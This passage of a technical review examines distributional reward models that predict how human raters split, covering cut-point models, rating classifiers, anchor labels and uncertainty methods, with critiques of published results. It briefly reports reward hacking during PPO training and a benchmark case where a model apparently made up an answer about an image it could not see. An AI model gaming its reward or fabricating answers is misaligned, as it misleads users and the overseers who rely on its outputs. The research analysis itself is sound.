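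For each pair, the model takes the two normal distributions and forms the distribution of the difference between the rewards, r_A − r_B. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B. Its variance is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is a correlation between the two rewards, explained below. Fixed cut points divide the possible differences into five intervals. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 stands for a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference for A, and anything from 1.5 upward for a significant preference for A. The negative side works the same way for B. The share of the distribution in each interval is the predicted share of raters who give that label. Training minimizes the KL divergence between these predicted shares and the actual ones, and for this reason Zhang and colleagues mark the model "KL".

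The cut points help with the problem of the bus timetable and the pet. Suppose the two responses in each pair have equal means, but the standard deviation of their difference is 0.5 for the timetable and 3 for the pet.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Significant preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 13% | 13% | 31% |

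The vote share would be 50% in both cases. With five labels the two pairs look different, and even a single evenly split pair can give information about spread. The cut points also fix the unit of measurement, which the earlier model left open, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten would now push nearly all the differences past 1.5. Later models trained on the same data fix the scale with anchor labels instead. The drawback of using the same cut points for everyone is that it assumes all raters mean the same thing by "slightly" and "significantly".

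The correlation ρ is meant to correct the assumption that the two rewards vary independently. Raters who find two responses alike will tend to like both or dislike both. Zhang and colleagues set ρ equal to the fraction of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 tuned on separate development data. For example, if half the raters call a tie, the constant is 1, and each reward has a standard deviation of 2, then the standard deviation of the difference drops from 2.83 to 2. The correction does not help when raters unanimously prefer one version of a divisive answer to another, because nobody calls a tie and ρ is zero. It also can be computed only during training, because a new pair has no votes.

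To find contested items, the model calculates

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

for each pair, where λ is a weight that the researchers tune on 500 development pairs. A low value marks a pair as contested. With λ at 1, and with the spread shared equally between the two responses, the timetable gets −0.7 and the pet question gets −4.2. A consensus item with a mean difference of 3 and standard deviations of 0.5 gets 2. A single score has only the first term to work with, so it would rank the timetable and the pet question level.

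### A classifier for ratings

The second remedy is a classifier that predicts the probability of each of the five possible ratings for a response, without assuming a normal distribution. Training again minimizes the KL divergence from the ratings people gave. Because the method needs a separate rating for each response, it works with HelpSteer2 but not with MultiPref. The classifier ranks two responses by their expected ratings and measures how divisive a response is by the predicted joint probability that raters give it a 1 or a 5. A response that half the raters would rate 1 and the other half 5 therefore gets a high divisiveness score, while one that nearly everyone would rate 3 gets a low score, although both have an expected rating of 3.

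### How well the models find contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested every model on two tasks. The first is preference accuracy, the share of individual votes for which the model scores the rater's choice higher. No model can get far above 50% on an evenly split pair, so accuracies of around two thirds are better than they look. The second is detecting pairs with significantly diverging preferences, measured by AUROC. For single-score models, they treated a small margin between the two responses' scores as the sign of disagreement.

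| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined ratings | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, every rating | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
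| Mean and variance (KL) | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier (KL) | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model is as accurate as the best single-score model on both datasets, so adding the second output does not reduce accuracy. The rating classifier is about two points less accurate than Bradley-Terry. The earlier model did far worse at predicting votes, at 0.533 and 0.574. This is probably partly because its training ignored ties and did not distinguish slight from significant preferences, but the two models also differ in the correlation term.

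All the single scores fall below 0.5 as detectors, but this is less damning than it looks because high-agreement ties, which the task counts as uncontested, also have small margins. A single-score model is therefore marked down for correctly giving two equally good responses the same score. The regression model's margins averaged 1.57 on high-agreement pairs and 1.34 on strongly opposed ones, so a small margin might have been a slightly useful signal if the test had contained only those two groups. On MultiPref, treating a large margin as the sign of disagreement would give the Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote an AUROC of 0.562, ahead of the earlier mean-and-variance model and about 0.05 behind the new one. The real weakness of a single score is that it doesn't distinguish indifferent raters from opposed ones. The test confirms this weakness but mixes it with the separate question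 of whether the score reflects disagreement at all.

The distributional models' own results are modest, with a best AUROC of 0.648. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, of which 150 are contested, as in HelpSteer2, and wants to catch half of the contested ones. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, it will flag 75 contested pairs and about 250 uncontested ones. Fewer than one flag in four would be correct, compared with about one in seven if pairs were flagged at random. This could be good enough to choose which pairs to send to more raters, but it would be a poor basis for deleting training data or switching an assistant to a fixed policy.

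If the 500 test pairs contain contested items in the same proportion as the full datasets, only about 55 are contested in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.04. The classifier's 0.648 is clearly above chance. On HelpSteer2, the new mean-and-variance model's 0.582 is only about two standard errors above chance, and its lead of 0.009 over the earlier model is too small to be meaningful.

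Noisy labels account for some of this. If half of all pairs divided people evenly, the other half had 90% support for one response, and any dissent among four raters made a pair "diverging", a detector that knew which pairs were which would still reach an AUROC of only 0.78. A plain classifier trained to predict directly whether a pair diverges would have been a better comparison than a perfect score. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the reward distributions add beyond the benefit of training on the pattern of votes.

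None of these figures measures calibration. The new mean-and-variance model predicts what fraction of raters will choose each of the five labels, so its predictions could be compared directly with the votes, but Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy and AUROC. Their training method also gives a reason to doubt that the model's unadjusted probabilities are calibrated. To keep any label from getting a probability of zero, they add 0.05 to each of the five predicted probabilities and rescale before computing the loss. The loss is lowest when the adjusted probabilities match the votes, so the unadjusted ones have to be more extreme. If 60% of raters choose a label, the best unadjusted prediction is 70%. Anyone using the model's probabilities would have to apply the same adjustment first, and the calibration would still need testing.

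### Divisive prompts in a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a model to remove contested pairs from training or treat them specially, but they applied it only to evaluation and did not train a language model this way. Many benchmarks use a strong language model to judge other models' responses, and a judge can be as decisive as a reward model. On MultiPref, the judge they tested picked a winner in 73.1% of high-agreement pairs, 73.8% of diverging pairs and 76.0% of strongly diverging pairs. When raters had split over whether to comply with a request from a set of potentially harmful prompts, the complying response won 68.4% of the time and lost 18.4%. An assistant that follows a consistent policy of caution would therefore lose points, even though human raters were divided.

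They applied the rating classifier to WildBench, a benchmark of prompts from real users that relies on such a judge. The classifier estimated how divisive five leading models' responses to each prompt were, and the researchers averaged the five estimates to score the prompt. They then read the 50 most divisive prompts, the top 5%. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight of the 50 were underspecified. In six of those eight, a model had asked the user for clarification, and its response lost five times.

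Unfairness to cautious models is therefore a real concern in this benchmark, but the exercise is weaker evidence that the detector works. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often refusals and ambiguous requests appear in random WildBench prompts, so the 21 and the 8 have no baseline. Some flagged prompts are also doubtful examples of differing taste. One linked to a picture of an integral and asked for its value by three methods. GPT-4-Turbo said it could not view images, asked for the expression, and scored 3 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image, went ahead, and scored 8. If Claude could not see the picture either, it made up its answer, and raters who preferred that answer would simply have been mistaken.

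### Twenty-five ratings per response

Three to five votes give only a rough idea of how people divide. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more. Their study is mainly about how similar different language models' responses are, but it also tests reward models on open-ended requests that have no single correct answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They took 50 prompts with 15 responses each, had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating with the scores of six highly ranked reward models.

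Across all 750 responses, the average correlation was 0.330, with individual models ranging from 0.084 to 0.462. Jiang and colleagues then ranked the responses by disagreement, measured as entropy, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the five options. The correlation fell to 0.292 for the 120 responses with the highest entropy, 0.228 for the top 90, 0.175 for the top 60 and near zero for the top 30. They conclude that reward models are less well calibrated to human ratings where people disagree, using "calibrated" to mean only correlated with the average rating.

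Much of this fall could occur even if the reward models were just as accurate on contested responses. When ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average has to be close to 3. Selecting for high entropy therefore selects responses with similar average ratings, and a correlation shrinks when there is less variation. If the averages in a subset vary half as much as in the full set, and a reward model's scores track them with the same slope and the same amount of error, a correlation of 0.33 drops to about 0.17. That is roughly the correlation for the top 60, although the published correlations aren't enough to work out how much the variation actually narrowed. The averages in these subsets are also less precise, because the 25 ratings behind each one are more scattered.

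Another part of the same study supports this explanation. Jiang and colleagues also selected responses with similar average ratings, regardless of disagreement. With one selection method, the correlation fell to 0.096 when they took the most similar 40% of the whole pool. It was 0.300 when they used that method to select similar responses separately for each prompt, which preserves the differences between prompts. Narrowing the range of ratings is evidently enough to lower the correlation substantially.

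The result also depends on the measure of disagreement. Jiang and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across six measures, but one measure gives the opposite result. When they ranked responses by the share of raters who did not choose the most common rating, the correlations for the same four subset sizes were 0.363, 0.377, 0.322 and 0.378, mostly above the figure for the full set. Chance may account for some of the difference, since a correlation based on 30 responses has a standard error of nearly 0.2.

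A fairer baseline would be how well people predict each other. One could split the 25 raters of each response into two groups and correlate the groups' averages within the same high-entropy subset. If that correlation fell as steeply as the reward models' did, the subset would contain less signal, and only a steeper fall for the models would be evidence against them. The study also includes 500 response pairs with 25 votes each. With 25 votes, the vote share on an evenly divided pair has a standard error of 0.1, compared with 0.25 in MultiPref, so these pairs would be better for testing whether a model with a second output predicts how people split.

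## Anchor labels: making the variance output identifiable

A reward model that gives each response a mean and a standard deviation can output standard deviations of almost any size and still predict exactly the same votes. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, published in May 2026, Fang, Han and colleagues try to resolve this ambiguity. They give each response two coarse quality labels, called anchors, and train the model on the labels and votes together.

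### What the votes leave open

The predicted vote share depends only on the difference in means divided by the combined spread. Adding the same constant to every mean therefore leaves it unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the first change leaves the predicted vote share unchanged, because the spread is fixed.

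Fang and colleagues connect this problem with a pattern in their results. When they trained a plain Gaussian model (a mean and a variance, learned from votes alone) on HelpSteer2, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated across responses, as if the variance output largely repeated the mean. But the two freedoms cannot explain this correlation, because shifting all the means, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number, does not change it.

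A shortage of comparisons is a more likely cause. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, not responses to different prompts, so each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different constant and scaled by a different multiplier without changing the predicted votes. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. Multiplying everything for the second prompt by 5 and then adding 10 to its means gives means of 15 and 10 and standard deviations of 5. Every predicted vote share stays the same, but the means and standard deviations of the four responses now have a correlation of 0.96.

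Each prompt also provides too little information. One pair of responses gives one vote share, from which the model has to infer two means and two standard deviations. Even after setting aside the constant and the multiplier, two unknowns remain. Four responses give six vote shares for six remaining unknowns, so four is the smallest number of responses that could determine them. The network does link prompts indirectly, because similar responses share its parameters. PersonalLLM, another dataset in the study, has about eight responses per prompt, so a weaker correlation there would support this explanation. The correlation may also be partly real, since excellent answers could divide people less than mediocre ones do.

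### Two thresholds for each response

One anchor label records whether a response's quality exceeds a low threshold, τ₁, and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold, τ₂. Together they sort responses into bad, normal and good. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chances of exceeding the two thresholds are

q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / σ)

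Applying the inverse of Φ to each probability gives z₁ and z₂, the number of standard deviations by which the mean lies above each threshold. So μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates μ, and the solution is

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

The table works through three cases with thresholds of −1 and 1.

| Chance of exceeding −1 | Chance of exceeding 1 | z₁ | z₂ | Standard deviation | Mean |
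|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | about 1 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.50 | about 2 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.48 | 0.50 | about 2 | about 2 |

The first two responses have the same mean but different spreads. A single threshold would not be enough, because a 0.84 chance of exceeding −1 fits both a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The thresholds also need to be placed sensibly. If they are very close together, the two labels are nearly always the same, and if they are extreme, almost every response falls on the same side.

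A developer could remove the two global freedoms without any labels, for instance by rescaling the outputs so that the average mean is 0 and the average standard deviation is 1. Anchors also place responses to different prompts on a common scale, which this rescaling does not do. The fixed cut points in Zhang and colleagues' model also set the unit of measurement, but they use existing human ratings of preference strength. Fang and colleagues identify *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* as the closest earlier work. It uses similar good, normal and bad labels to train a model that outputs a categorical distribution.

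### Training on votes and anchors together

Like the earlier mean-and-variance models, this one has two outputs, each computed from a weighted sum of a shared backbone's internal state. The first sum is the mean. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵗ), turns the second sum, t, into a positive variance.

The loss is the sum of two parts:

loss = preference loss + λ × anchor loss

The preference loss is the usual soft-label cross-entropy on the votes, and the anchor loss is the cross-entropy over the three quality classes. In the first row of the table, the model gives "bad" a probability of 0.16, "normal" 0.68 and "good" 0.16, so the anchor loss is 0.39 if the label is "normal" and 1.83 if it is "good". Fang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for their language-model experiments.

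They also prove that the errors in both the mean and the variance shrink as the data grows. The smaller of the two datasets limits the accuracy, so more votes will not make up for a lack of anchors. At best, the guaranteed error falls as fast as the classical theory of fitting unknown smooth curves allows, which is very slow when the backbone's internal state contains thousands of numbers. With 3,000 numbers and curves of ordinary smoothness, the formula implies that halving the error could take 2¹⁵⁰⁰ times as much data. The theorem is therefore evidence that the two outputs have a single correct answer, but developers can't use it to estimate how many labels they need. It also treats the backbone as fixed and assumes that the anchor labels and the votes come from the same underlying distribution of quality.

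In a simulation with 10,000 artificial preference pairs, where the true means and standard deviations were known, the anchored model recovered both more accurately than the plain Gaussian model did. It stayed ahead even when the researchers replaced 40% of the anchor labels with wrong ones. But they drew each simulated anchor label at random from the response's true quality distribution, so the labels contained information about that distribution's spread. They did not produce the anchors this way in their experiments on real data.

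### Anchors from models, votes from several sources

Existing preference datasets rarely contain the labels that the method needs, so Fang and colleagues generated them with an existing single-score reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, and with two language models acting as judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judges rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Instruction following and factual correctness each counted for 25% of a judge's total score, completeness for 20%, and clarity, conciseness and safety for 10% each. Each source gave each response one score, and the researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so about a quarter of the responses were labelled bad and a quarter good.

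The votes came from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. In PersonalLLM, the ten voters are themselves reward models, so its split votes are not disagreements among people. In all four datasets, the researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side, ignored how strong a preference was, and discarded every pair whose votes split evenly. This removed many of the most contested items, and the remaining vote shares do not distinguish indifferent raters from opposed ones.

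### Different winners on two benchmarks

Fang and colleagues trained models on Llama 3 backbones of about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes the original RewardBench as a set of simple classification tasks in domains such as style and safety. Each pair in RewardBench has one designated right answer. PPE-P, whose labels are human votes, is the human-preference part of the benchmark introduced in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

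The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter models trained on two of the datasets. The anchored model here uses labels from DeepSeek-Flash.

| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, hard labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
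| MultiPref | Plain Gaussian | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Anchored Gaussian | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, hard labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3 | Plain Gaussian | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anchored Gaussian | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

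After training on MultiPref, the anchored model is 8.7 points more accurate than soft-label Bradley-Terry on RewardBench and has a much lower Brier score. Anchoring also lowers the Gaussian model's cross-entropy on RewardBench from 0.584 to 0.502. On the human votes in PPE-P, however, soft-label Bradley-Terry is slightly better on accuracy and Brier score, and its cross-entropy is 0.665, compared with 0.672 for the anchored model and 0.680 for the plain Gaussian.

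On RewardBench the designated answer is always right, so a model that gives it a probability of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.16, while one that gives it 0.99 scores almost zero. On PPE-P the labels are votes, so predicting the vote share gives the best score on average. Hedging in line with the votes therefore worsens a model's Brier score on RewardBench and improves it on PPE-P. For example, the hard-label model trained on MultiPref has a better Brier score than the soft-label model on RewardBench and a far worse one on PPE-P. RewardBench also tests the kind of clear-cut quality that the judges score, so anchors that transfer the judges' standards should help more there.

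Only the PPE-P results are relevant to calibration to human preferences, and PPE-P has one verdict per pair, not a vote share. The held-out portions of MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain several human votes per pair, so they would test calibration more directly. Fang and colleagues used held-out data to choose which version of each model to keep, but their main comparison uses the two outside benchmarks.

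The results for the 1-billion-parameter models cover all four datasets. The anchored rows below give the range across the three anchor sources, and each cell shows the Brier score followed by the cross-entropy.

| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier; cross-entropy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier; cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 44.7% | 0.264; 0.726 | 55.6% | 0.248; 0.696 |
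| MultiPref | Plain Gaussian | 48.1% | 0.264; 0.729 | 56.8% | 0.246; 0.687 |
| MultiPref | Anchored Gaussian | 55.6–67.0% | 0.216–0.241; 0.626–0.681 | 55.7–56.8% | 0.243–0.247; 0.679–0.693 |
| HelpSteer2 | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.2% | 0.204; 0.596 | 57.3% | 0.241; 0.679 |
| HelpSteer2 | Plain Gaussian | 68.7% | 0.219; 0.720 | 56.3% | 0.263; 0.768 |
| HelpSteer2 | Anchored Gaussian | 72.7–74.9% | 0.198–0.206; 0.590–0.609 | 56.7–57.4% | 0.241–0.252; 0.676–0.714 |
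| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 69.1% | 0.222; 0.814 | 59.0% | 0.276; 0.883 |
| HelpSteer3 | Plain Gaussian | 65.7% | 0.237; 0.959 | 58.0% | 0.275; 0.938 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anchored Gaussian | 70.0–71.6% | 0.202–0.220; 0.631–0.733 | 58.3–60.2% | 0.254–0.258; 0.748–0.788 |
| PersonalLLM | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.3% | 0.239; 0.722 | 57.5% | 0.262; 0.759 |
| PersonalLLM | Plain Gaussian | 70.6% | 0.236; 0.715 | 57.8% | 0.260; 0.752 |
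| PersonalLLM | Anchored Gaussian | 70.3–71.7% | 0.210–0.223; 0.630–0.651 | 58.2–58.8% | 0.245–0.249; 0.702–0.707 |

A model that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a cross-entropy of 0.693. After training on HelpSteer3, the 1-billion-parameter models all score worse than this on PPE-P because they are overconfident, even though they pick the preferred response 58% to 60% of the time. Anchoring reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it. Dividing all the margins by a constant might work about as well, but the study does not include that baseline.

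For models with 8 billion parameters, how much anchoring improves RewardBench accuracy depends on the training data. When trained on MultiPref, the anchored models score 80.7% to 83.1%, compared with 78.3% for the plain Gaussian model and 72.6% for soft-label Bradley-Terry. When trained on HelpSteer2, the anchored models score 87.6% to 88.8%, essentially the same as the plain Gaussian model's 88.2%. Anchoring still lowers the Brier score on PPE-P after HelpSteer2 training, from 0.247 to between 0.229 and 0.234.

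The plain Gaussian model has no consistent advantage over Bradley-Terry. On RewardBench, it scores 5.7 points higher in one comparison of 8-billion-parameter models and 3.5 points lower in one comparison of 1-billion-parameter models. According to Fang and colleagues, Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley master's thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, also found that the two perform about equally well. They take this as a sign that the variance needs anchors before it can be useful. But these benchmarks do not test whether the variance measures disagreement, so similar scores would be unsurprising even if the variance were correct.

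Small differences in these tables should be treated with caution. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models with identical configurations can disagree with one another. The tables have no error bars, so a gap of about one point, such as soft-label Bradley-Terry's lead on PPE-P after MultiPref training, may not reappear in a second training run. The 8.7-point gain on RewardBench is harder to attribute to variation between runs.

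### Choosing and training with the anchored reward

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models, trained on MultiPref, to select responses. A 1-billion-parameter language model wrote 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model chose the best of the first N, for N from 1 to 64. The researchers judged the choices with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, as a stand-in for true quality. The anchored models chose better responses than every baseline, and the one with Skywork anchors did best. The two Bradley-Terry models and the plain Gaussian performed about equally.

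Fang and colleagues then scored responses by a quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done with jailbreaks. Lower quantiles, which subtract more standard deviations from the mean, selected responses that UltraRM scored higher. Fang and colleagues conclude that penalizing uncertainty makes selection more reliable.

This result is easier to explain if σ measures the reward model's own error than if it measures disagreement among people. If a reward model scores 64 equally good responses, half of them accurately and half with large random errors, the highest score will nearly always belong to one of the badly measured responses, because some of their errors are large and positive. Subtracting a multiple of the error size from each score makes this less likely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* proposes penalizing variance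 for this reason and proves that this reduces risk when rewards are uncertain. UltraRM gives a single score that doesn't measure whether people are divided, so the test cannot show that the quantile rule avoids divisive responses.

Another, simpler possibility is that responses with high predicted spread also tend to be worse, so subtracting the spread just adds a second estimate of quality to the first. A test could hold the predicted mean constant and check whether responses with larger predicted spreads get more variable UltraRM scores or only lower ones.

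In the last experiment, the researchers trained the language model on 20,000 examples with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. UltraRM's scores stayed high and stable when the reward came from an anchored model. The scores soon fell when it came from hard-label Bradley-Terry or the plain Gaussian, a sign of reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward.

The scale of the reward matters here because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting from the starting model by ten. Anchors fix the scale, while a plain Gaussian model can settle on any scale that fits the votes. The hard-label model also has larger margins than the soft-label one, which weakens the penalty in the same way. The published settings use a penalty coefficient of 0.02 and list no step that puts the different rewards on the same scale. Part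 of the anchored models' stability could therefore come from a more suitable reward scale. A developer could test this by rescaling the other rewards or tuning the penalty for each model.

### What the learned spread measures

For the variance to represent human disagreement, the anchor labels would have to vary when people disagree. But a judge or reward model gives each response a single score, and that score fixes both labels. The anchored model's variance can therefore reflect only uncertainty about which class the external score falls into. As the model gets better at predicting that score, its probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the variance shrinks. With thresholds of −1 and 1, for example, exceedance probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 give a standard deviation of only 0.32.

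Suppose half of all raters value an answer at 3, the other half value it at −3, and the judge gives it a 0. The judge then labels the answer "normal" every time, so the anchor loss trains the model to predict a small spread, although the real standard deviation is 3. If raters supplied the labels, nearly half would call the answer good and nearly half would call it bad. Exceedance probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would then give a standard deviation of about 8. This is too high, because a normal distribution fits two opposed groups badly, but it would at least flag the answer as divisive.

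The judges' instructions make the mismatch worse. They tell the judge to be objective and to ignore length and style when scoring. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common cause of split votes, and that format was another frequent cause. A judge that follows these instructions will tend to give similar scores to a long and a short answer of equal quality, even if people disagree about which they prefer.

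The votes influence the variance, and with λ at 0.1 they have more weight in the loss than the anchors. But where the votes leave the spread undetermined, the anchors determine it almost alone, however small their weight. Fang and colleagues found that anchoring weakened the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation, and they interpret this as a separation of quality from uncertainty about preferences. However, a weaker correlation does not show that the standard deviation tracks disagreement. HelpSteer2 has several people's ratings of each response, so the predicted standard deviations could be compared with the actual spread of those ratings.

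### Identification or extra information

None of the baselines received the external labels. The anchored models may therefore have benefited both from a variance that the data could determine and from extra information about which responses are good. Learning from that extra information is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, often stronger one.

Fixing the global shift and scale of the outputs cannot directly explain the benchmark gains. Accuracy, the Brier score and cross-entropy depend only on the predicted preference probabilities, which stay the same when the outputs are shifted or rescaled. Best-of-N selection also picks the same response, whether the score is the mean or a quantile. Anchors might still help indirectly, by steering training toward a solution that works better on new pairs, but the more obvious explanation is that they add information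 about quality.

The experiments with fewer labels also suggest this. With half the anchor labels, the 1-billion-parameter models still beat nearly all the baselines in RewardBench accuracy, which Fang and colleagues present as evidence that the method needs little additional data. In the simulation, however, performance kept improving as the share of labeled responses rose from 10% to 100%. A few hundred labels would be enough to set one constant and one multiplier for the whole model, so the model must have learned something about individual responses from the later labels.

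The anchor sources' own results are consistent with distillation, but they also show its limits.

| Anchor source | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3B) | 93.1% | 0.060 | 66.5% | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 0.090 | 59.3% | 0.229 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 0.102 | 57.6% | 0.234 |

All three sources beat the MultiPref-trained Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench by at least ten points, so their anchors had plenty of room to improve it. On PPE-P, DeepSeek-Flash is less accurate than that model, and training with its anchors brought no improvement. But the sources' accuracy did not fully determine how well the anchored models performed. The model trained on HelpSteer3 with DeepSeek-Flash anchors scored 83.8% on RewardBench, above DeepSeek-Flash. At 3 billion parameters, Flash anchors also worked better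 than Pro anchors with both MultiPref and HelpSteer3, although Pro is the more accurate judge.

The Skywork model is more accurate on both benchmarks than any of the anchored 8-billion-parameter models, despite being less than half their size and producing a single score. A developer who only wants accuracy could use it directly. But it is overconfident about human votes, with a cross-entropy of 1.063 on PPE-P, compared with 0.652 for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its anchors and MultiPref's votes. Most of that improvement does not require anchors or a variance, since soft-label Bradley-Terry on the same backbone and votes has a cross-entropy of 0.663.

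A fair control would give Bradley-Terry the same anchor labels. It could use the same two thresholds and three-class loss while keeping its constant spread. If it matched the anchored Gaussian model, the gains would come from the external scores. If the Gaussian model still did better on human votes, that would be evidence that modeling the variance helps.

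## Disjoint heads: separating disagreement among people from uncertainty in the model

The learned spread in the anchored model could reflect disagreement among raters or the reward model's own error. Collecting more votes would reduce the error but not the disagreement, so a developer needs to know which one an output measures.

Suppose four raters split 2 to 2 over one pair and a hundred raters split 50 to 50 over another. A model trained only on vote shares has the same target, 50%, for both pairs, but the hundred votes are much stronger evidence that raters as a whole are about evenly divided. If 80% of all raters prefer A, four random raters will still split evenly about 15% of the time, while a hundred will do so about once in 60 billion tries. If every vote share was equally likely beforehand, the 2 to 2 split leaves a 95% range of about 15% to 85% for the true share, so the first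 pair could still have a large majority on one side. The 50 to 50 split narrows the range to about 40% to 60%.

A single confidence figure can also miss disagreement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) audited a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments, each with the fraction of raters who called it toxic. The closeness of the model's prediction to 50% was no better than chance at identifying the quarter of comments that divided raters most (AUROC 0.46). Averaging the model's uncertainty over six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, raised the AUROC to 0.75. The gain was much smaller on a subset of 435 comments, from 0.56 to 0.61. However, the original confidence figure was better at identifying which automatic decisions were risky enough to send to a person. These are moderation decisions, not preference pairs, but they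 show that a measure can be the better one for finding risky decisions and still fail to detect disagreement among raters.

### Measuring what the model does not know

The usual way to measure a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models from different random starting points and compare their scores. The models should agree where training data are plentiful, but the standard deviation of their scores grows where data are sparse, because each model extrapolates differently. To save computing power, many developers use one shared backbone for the whole ensemble and train only the heads separately.

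A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of this estimate at √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is 71% for five. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members. Members can also make the same mistake, which the variance between them would not show.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one head. It represents initial uncertainty about the head's weights as a normal distribution, then updates that distribution with the votes. A common shortcut, the Laplace approximation, fits a normal distribution around the best weights. A formula then gives the variance of any response's score, so there is no need to run several models.

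In the simplest case, the head has one weight, which equals the margin for one kind of pair. The weight's variance is 1 before any votes arrive. On an evenly split pair, each vote adds 0.25 to the precision (1 divided by the variance). After four votes the precision is 2 and the standard deviation of the margin is 0.71; after a hundred votes they are 26 and 0.20. The predicted preference stays at 50%. The model's measured uncertainty shrinks as votes arrive, as a developer wants, but it is low for every well-sampled pair, whether people are divided or unanimous.

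### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares ensembles and Bayesian methods. Most earlier studies adopted a single method and judged it by its effect on later training. The researchers classify mean-and-variance reward models as measuring aleatoric uncertainty and exclude them.

Each model in the study produces a score r and an uncertainty u for every response, which define a range from r − βu to r + βu. (This β is a scaling factor, not the penalty coefficient in reinforcement learning.) Suppose response A has a score of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.4, and response B has a score of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.3. With β at 1, the ranges are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.7 to 1.3. They do not overlap, so the prediction that A wins counts as confident. The scores give a 73% probability that a rater prefers A, and the ends of the ranges give bounds of 57% and 85%. With β at 2, the ranges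 overlap and the prediction is no longer confident.

These ranges need a common zero point. Two heads could agree on every margin while one gives all its scores 5 points higher, and the ensemble would look uncertain about responses on which its heads agree. The study's ensemble is trained with a penalty on the squared sum of the scores for each pair of responses, which pulls the two scores toward opposite sides of zero. Another penalty keeps each head near its own random starting point, which helps preserve differences between heads where the data provide little information.

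To rank the models, the researchers combine accuracy and confidence. With w for the fraction of pairs predicted correctly, CT for the fraction predicted both confidently and correctly, and CF for the fraction predicted confidently but wrongly, the ranking score is

CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

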